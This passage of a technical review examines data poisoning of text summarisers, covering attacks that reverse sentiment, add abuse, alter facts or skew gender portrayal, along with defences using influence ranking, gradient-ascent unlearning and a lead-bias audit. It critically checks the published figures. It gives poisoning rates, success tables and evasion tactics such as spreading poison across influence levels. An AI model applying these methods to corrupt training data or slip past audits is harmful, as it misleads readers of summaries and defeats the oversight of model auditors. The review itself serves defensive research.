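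A fairer count includes only pictures where a clean model with the same fine-tuning mentions the cat, and it accepts a list of synonyms for "cat". A company that has only the suspect model can use human captions to choose the pictures instead, but this raises the floor.

ONION-R works by deleting words, so it can't fix a caption that leaves something out. Checking that each statement in the caption is true of the picture doesn't catch omissions either, such as a failure to mention the cat. To notice the omission, somebody has to start from the picture and list what the caption should contain.

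## Poisoned summaries without a trigger

An attacker can also make a summariser summarise ordinary articles incorrectly by altering some of the summaries in its training data. The attacker leaves the articles unchanged and adds no trigger. This is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because the bad behaviour doesn't depend on a condition that the attacker chose.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, poisoned three older summarisers: BART, T5 and Pegasus. In one attack, GPT-3.5 rewrote training summaries to reverse their sentiment. In the other, GPT-2 added abusive remarks. One test article described the theft of rare books from a warehouse near London. A model trained with a tenth of the summaries reversed wrote that the thieves had not stolen the books, cut holes in the roof or used ropes. The text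 is fluent and most of its words are right, so the errors would hardly lower its ROUGE score.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, add two subtler aims, factual distortion and representational bias. To distort facts, GPT-5-mini changes a single name, place, date or number in each summary. To introduce bias, it changes how a summary portrays a group, for instance by swapping pronouns or job titles so that leaders are more often men.

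In the 2024 experiments, each model was fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs. The table shows how often T5 inverted the sentiment of its summaries when the attacker had used BART to choose which pairs to alter. Multi-News contains news stories, and Multi-XScience contains scientific abstracts.

| Share of training pairs poisoned | Reversed summaries, Multi-News | Reversed summaries, Multi-XScience | Abusive summaries, Multi-News |
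|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 58% | 8% |
| 30% | 89% | 77% | 38% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% | 78% |

The last column understates the effect of the abusive attack because it counts inverted sentiment, not abuse. At 15% poisoning and above, the summaries' average toxicity was between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1.

These attacks need far more poisoned data than a backdoor, which can work with 1% or less. This is probably because a trigger lets the model learn two separate behaviours, one for inputs with the trigger and one for inputs without it. Without a trigger, every altered summary conflicts with the clean summaries of similar articles.

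### Why trigger detectors don't apply

Trigger inversion searches for an addition to the input that causes the bad behaviour, but here the behaviour occurs without one. ONION works by deleting odd words from the input, and here there is no such word to delete. STRIP looks for outputs that stay the same when the input changes, but a summary that negates its article changes with the article. In the 2026 tests, detectors of this kind caught fewer than 4% of cases.

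Some of the defences covered earlier don't depend on a trigger. CleanGen compares each token's probability with a reference model's, so it could in principle replace the "not" in "have not stolen". Anyone who checks a few summaries against their articles would also notice the worst attacks, without having to guess a trigger. A skew in how summaries portray women is much harder to notice this way, because each summary may look unremarkable by itself.

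### Lead bias and copying

Summarisers tend to rely too much on the beginning of a text, a problem called lead bias. News stories usually put the main facts first, so a model trained on them learns to favour the opening.

Newer models show related biases. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one for each side and one neutral, and asked for a balanced overview of each set in all six orders. An article's BERTScore similarity to the overview was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first. ROUGE-L and a measure of factual consistency showed no significant effect, so the bias is real but small, at least on this topic. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were least faithful to documents in the middle of the input.

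Poisoning also changed how the summarisers wrote. Thota and Nilizadeh noticed in 2024 that poisoned models began to copy sentences from the article where clean ones would rephrase. The change appeared at 7.5% poisoning in BART and at 10% in T5 and Pegasus. To measure it, they turned every sentence into a vector $e$, found the closest source sentence $d_i$ for each of the $m$ summary sentences $s_j$, and averaged the similarities:

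$$\text{copying score}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i\,\cos\big(e(s_j),\,e(d_i)\big)$$

A high score doesn't prove that a model copied anything word for word. "Thieves have not stolen the books" is probably very close to "Thieves have stolen the books" by this measure. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be sentences that follow the source's wording closely but reverse its meaning. The 2024 paper leaves the cause of the change to later work.

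### Tracing the damage to training pairs

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* offers one defence for a company that has the training data and another for a company that has only the finished model. In the first, the defender fine-tunes a model on all the data, including the poisoned pairs, and estimates how much each pair influenced the result.

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ of a training pair lists, for each weight in the model, how the loss on that pair would change if the weight moved. For a clean pair $t$ held back for checking, the influence of training pair $i$ is

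$$I(i,t)=-\nabla L_t^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i$$

where the matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. A positive value means that giving pair $i$ more weight in training would raise the loss on $t$.

For a model with 400 million weights, $H$ has $1.6\times10^{17}$ entries, so nobody can invert it directly. Earlier methods replaced it with an average of products of gradients, layer by layer. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, added a shortcut. They invert a separate matrix for each training example and average the results, although the correct order is to average first and then invert:

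$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ for one layer, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the matrices invertible. Each matrix on the right is as large as the one on the left, but it is built from a single gradient, so its inverse has a simple formula and the computer never has to store the matrix.

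The two sides can differ considerably. For example, with a single weight, gradients of 1 and 3, and $\lambda=1$, the left side is $1/6=0.17$ and the right side is $(1/2+1/10)/2=0.30$. The error rescales every score equally when there is only one weight, but it can change the ranking when there are many. Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so they recommend the method mainly for LoRA.

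Thota and Nilizadeh average each pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents, rank the pairs by the absolute value of that average, and keep the top 20% as suspects. The suspects therefore include both the pairs that most improve the model's clean summaries and those that most damage them, and a later step has to separate the two groups.

A defender without clean documents is supposed to build a set from the pairs with the lowest influence, but calculating influence requires clean documents. An attacker who deliberately poisons low-influence pairs would also get them into the "clean" set.

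### Whether influence finds the poison

The table shows detection at 10% poisoning for the models with the best and worst results. The first figure is the share of poisoned pairs in the top 20%. Precision and recall describe the pairs that remain after the content checks.

| Attack | BART: in top 20% / precision / recall | Vicuna-13B: in top 20% / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentiment | 86% / 95% / 93% | 80% / 90% / 88% |
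| Abuse | 83% / 96% / 94% | 76% / 91% / 89% |
| Factual distortion | 81% / 92% / 90% | 74% / 88% / 86% |
| Representational bias | 78% / 90% / 88% | 71% / 86% / 84% |

A random choice would put 20% of the poison in the top 20%, so the ranking clearly works in these tests. But the recall figures don't fit the paper's definition. The content checks only remove pairs from the list of suspects, so they can't recover a poisoned pair ranked outside the top 20%. For reversed sentiment on BART, 86% of the poisoned pairs reached the top 20%, so recall can't be higher than that, yet the paper reports 93%. If the published recall covers only poisoned pairs that reached the top 20%, the overall figure is $0.86\times0.93=80\%$ for that attack and 60% for representational bias on Vicuna.

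Elsewhere, the paper says that 87–89% of the poisoned pairs rank in the top 20%, which is higher than any figure in its detailed results. That is impossible when more than about 23% of the pairs are poisoned. If 5,000 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned, for example, the top 2,000 can include at most 40% of the poisoned ones. The introduction reports 85.3% recovery for poisoning rates from 2.5% to 50%, but the main results for this defence cover only 5% to 20%.

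The attack may also have made the test easier. In the 2024 experiments, the attacker used a method inspired by DataInf to choose influential pairs to alter. The 2026 attacks follow that framework, so the defender may be looking for poisoned pairs with much the same method that the attacker used to choose them.

An independent test suggests that influence is less reliable for other kinds of poison. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. They then used DataInf to find the 20 training examples that contributed most to the models' harmful answers. These included only 13.6% of the harmful examples on Llama-2 and 10.1% on Mistral, while random guessing would find 8%. Comparing the models' internal representations instead found 51.3% on Llama-2 and 16.1% on Mistral.

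The two tests differ. Li and colleagues started from one harmful answer at a time and made a much narrower selection, and their harmful examples hadn't been picked for high influence. Their results still make it risky to assume that poisoned examples always rank near the top for influence.

### Four checks on content

Each of the four checks looks for one of the attacks:

- A sentiment classifier labels the article and the summary positive, neutral or negative. The check flags a pair only if one is positive and the other negative.
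- Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flags a summary that contains abuse or other unsafe content although its article is neutral.
- AlignScore, which estimates how well the article supports the summary, flags pairs below a threshold set on clean data.
- The bias check counts negative descriptions near each group that the summary mentions, and flags a large gap between the highest and lowest counts.

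Failing any one check is enough to make a suspect pair count as poisoned.

Whoever designs these checks has to anticipate the attacker's aim. A spun summariser might produce favourable summaries of neutral articles, and these would pass the sentiment check because a change from neutral to positive is only half an inversion. The bias check seems unable to detect one of the paper's own examples, a summary that makes a chief executive male, because that summary describes no one negatively and so adds nothing to the gap. Checking one summary at a time also cannot reveal that men appear as leaders too often across thousands of them. These limits make the bias check's recall of 84% to 88% hard to explain.

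It is also unclear how much the influence ranking adds, since the checks could run on the whole dataset. Suppose the checks catch 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 3% of clean ones, and that 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned. On the whole dataset, they would flag 900 poisoned pairs and 270 clean ones, for a precision of 77%. If the top 20% by influence holds 860 poisoned pairs and 1,140 clean ones, running the checks only on that group would flag 774 poisoned pairs and 34 clean ones, for a precision of 96%. The ranking removes most of the false alarms but misses another 126 poisoned pairs. A defender who plans to retrain would lose little by discarding 270 clean pairs, and would probably do better without the ranking.

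### Gradient-ascent unlearning

Ordinary training changes the weights to make the loss on each example smaller. To make the model forget the flagged pairs, Thota and Nilizadeh do the opposite:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\sum_{i\in B_k}\nabla L_i(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights after $k$ steps, $B_k$ is a batch of 16 flagged pairs, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The defender takes at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, the defender measures ROUGE-1 on 500 clean pairs and goes back to the previous version if the score has fallen below 95% of its starting value.

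The method needs that safeguard because the loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which has no upper limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can therefore keep raising the loss by pushing the probability of the old answer towards zero. The loss is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. The changes can damage the rest of the model well before the probability falls that low.

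Gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that the final weights depend on the path they took during training, so a few steps of gradient ascent may not recover the weights that training without the poisoned data would have produced. According to *Ascent Fails to Forget*, the method often fails because the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically related.

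Poisoned summaries share an unusual amount of text with good ones. An abusive summary can contain the whole original summary with one remark added at the end. If the only error in "The company lost £8 million in the year to March" is the figure, gradient ascent still makes every word of the sentence less likely. Penalising only the altered words would make more sense, but the defender would have to identify them first.

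The published settings also leave the amount of unlearning unclear. Fifty batches of 16 make 800 pairs, less than one pass through the roughly 1,000 flagged pairs in a typical run, yet the paper estimates 50,000 updates. It also describes the step size as a tenth of the fine-tuning rate, but the printed step size of $10^{-5}$ is half the printed fine-tuning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

### How much behaviour came back

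The tests cover nine models, from T5-small to Vicuna-13B, and six datasets of news, encyclopedic and scientific texts. The table compares methods at 10% poisoning. Recovery is meant to be the share of poisoned cases in which the model no longer shows the attacker's behaviour on new documents.

| Method | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 (0 to 1) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged pairs and retrain | 100% | 0 | 18 |
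| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| SISA: train on ten separate parts, retrain those affected | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 |
| Prune neurons active on flagged pairs | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |
| TracIn, another influence estimate, then unlearn | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 |

On this evidence, retraining is clearly the better choice. Both of the top two methods first require a 14-minute influence calculation, so retraining takes 32 minutes in total and gradient ascent takes 28. Saving four minutes hardly justifies leaving 15% of the cases unrepaired. These times don't support the paper's claim of a four- to sixfold saving. The saving could be real for larger models, where unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours, though the influence calculation took about three hours.

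The perfect score for retraining is also suspicious, because ordinary summarisers make factual errors, and even a model trained on clean data should fail some of the factual checks. Perhaps full recovery was defined as the retrained model's performance. SISA's low score is equally puzzling, since SISA also retrains without the flagged pairs.

Recovery is measured with much the same classifiers that chose which pairs to unlearn. If the sentiment classifier misreads sarcasm, the defender will miss sarcastic summaries in the training data and any sarcasm that remains in the model's output. A different judge, or human readers, would have made the 85.3% much more convincing.

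ROUGE adds little evidence about whether unlearning worked. Ordinary test inputs measure only whether a defence has damaged a backdoored model, but when the poisoning has no trigger, they should also show whether the correct summaries have returned. A real repair should raise ROUGE slightly, if anything, yet in every model it was 0.003 to 0.005 lower after unlearning than before. A drop that small shows only that the summaries didn't collapse.

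The copying score is better evidence because it wasn't used to choose the pairs. Clean models scored 0.59 to 0.71, poisoned ones 0.77 to 0.90, and repaired ones 0.62 to 0.74. A model whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.85 after poisoning and fell to 0.71 after repair would have recovered 93% of its normal behaviour. The paper reports 94–96% recovery in its introduction and 92–96% in its results. Running gradient ascent on random pairs would show whether the improvement depends on finding the poisoned pairs, or whether any push away from the training summaries makes a model copy less.

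### Testing a model through its first sentences

A company that has only the finished model can't trace training pairs, so the other defence uses lead bias, a summariser's tendency to rely on the opening of a text. Thota and Nilizadeh argue that poisoning strengthens this bias, so small changes to the opening will alter a poisoned model's summaries more than a clean model's.

One article in the 2024 tests reports that residents of Samara, in Russia, had to shower in pairs to save water for visiting football fans. The original summary opens with this, but when the researchers replaced letters in "save" with lookalikes from another alphabet, the model left the whole sentence out. They tested eleven changes in total, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases and moving the first document to the end.

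The defender measures how often the summaries omit the lead sentences, before and after such changes, and calculates the sensitivity to adversarial perturbations (SAP):

$$\text{SAP}=\frac{\text{omission rate after changes}-\text{omission rate before}}{\text{omission rate before}}$$

SAP is 1.5 if omissions rise from 20% to 50%, and 0.5 if they rise from 20% to 30%. The stated rule flags a model whose score is at least two standard deviations above the mean for known clean models.

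Clean models averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 10% poisoning, the average was 8.2 for reversed sentiment and 8.7 for abuse, and at 50% it was 10.4 to 10.9. Thota and Nilizadeh report that SAP detected every poisoned model without a false alarm. A method based on a classifier's sensitivity detected 70–82%, and one based on perplexity detected 55–68%.

The printed rule gives a threshold of $3.0+2\times1.5=6.0$, but the tests used 7.5. The difference matters for clean models with a strong lead bias. In the 2024 results, a clean Gemini 1.0 Pro omitted the lead sentences of 5% of news inputs before the changes and 37% on average afterwards. This gives a SAP of 6.3, which counts as poisoned at a threshold of 6.0 but not at 7.5.

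SAP also has a maximum that depends on the starting rate. Omissions can't exceed 100%, so a model that omits the lead sentences 20% of the time can score at most 4. Clean BART, T5 and Pegasus omitted them in 13% to 31% of cases in 2024, so their maximum scores range from 2.2 to 6.9. To score above 7.5, a poisoned version would have to omit them less than 12% of the time on unaltered articles.

A high score might therefore come from a small denominator. A model whose omissions rise to 80% scores 3 if it started at 20% and 9 if it started at 8%. If poisoned models copy more and take more from the opening, that alone would raise their SAP. The defender might learn as much by counting how often a model keeps the first sentence of an ordinary article.

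The separation may also be less clean than the averages suggest. If individual poisoned models vary as much as clean ones, about a third of them would fall below 7.5, given their average of 8.2. The claim of perfect detection holds only if they vary much less.

### Attackers who know the defence

Thota and Nilizadeh tested attackers who try to avoid detection, including one who spread the poison evenly over pairs with high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, which is surprisingly good given that only a third of the poison was in the most influential group. Altering a summary may itself raise a pair's influence. If so, the defence depends less on which pairs the attacker chooses than the original attack suggests, and this would be worth testing directly.

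Another attacker combined all four aims in one dataset, which lowered recall only to 85.9%. The average SAP was 8.1 for the spread-out attack and 9.3 for the combined attack, both above 7.5.

The paper gives conflicting figures for recovery. The introduction reports 78–82% under these attacks, down from 85.3%, but the detailed results give 89.2% and 90.8%, compared with 90.5% for the standard attack. The 78–82% range is safer for planning.

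A further test moved the changes from the first sentences to the middle or end of the document, and the average SAP was still 8.2. The paper describes this as a failed evasion, but the defender, not the attacker, chooses where to make the changes during an audit. The result is more interesting as evidence against the explanation for SAP. If changes anywhere have about the same effect, poisoned models may be fragile in general rather than especially reliant on the opening.

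### Independent evidence and a rival audit

Nobody appears to have published a replication of *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* or a rival defence for trigger-free poisoning of summarisers. Related work gives reasons for caution about unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example, which is more information than any real defender has. None of the methods removed all the types of poisoning tested on image classifiers and language models. The researchers concluded that unlearning offers little benefit over retraining for now.

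Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that if a defender finds only part of the poison, the rest can put a trigger back into the retrained model. Missed poison may matter less when there is no trigger. If a defender removes 90% of the poison from a dataset that was 10% poisoned, about 1% of the dataset is still poisoned, and in the 2024 summariser tests even 5% caused only slight changes.

The closest related work covers language models more generally. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks that insert chosen content, such as a country's name, whenever a model performs one particular task. No word in the input triggers the insertion, although the task itself plays a similar role. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for such attacks. The defender needs to query both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, but doesn't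 need the training data or a clean fine-tuned model.

The audit compares the suspect model's next-token probabilities with the base model's on 141 candidate tasks and keeps the three tasks where they differ most. It then collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and none of the base model's. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses.

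The audit identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time, so most of the models it missed had weak attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models because the phrase "make sure" recurred in that model's dialogue summaries. Checking all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, without first choosing three, flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

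None of the three poisoned tasks was summarisation, and the audit would probably miss most of the attacks on summarisers. False figures differ between articles, so they leave no repeated phrase. Reversed summaries repeat "not", but the audit ignores common words. Abuse would be easier to catch if the model kept using the same insult.

A defender who has the base model could adapt the comparison by having both models summarise the same articles and checking every sentence against its source. A jump in unsupported sentences would reveal negations and false figures, even if the defender had no repeated phrase to look for and no list of suspected aims. To detect a skew in how summaries portray a group, the defender would instead have to count the roles and descriptions given to that group across many summaries from both models.
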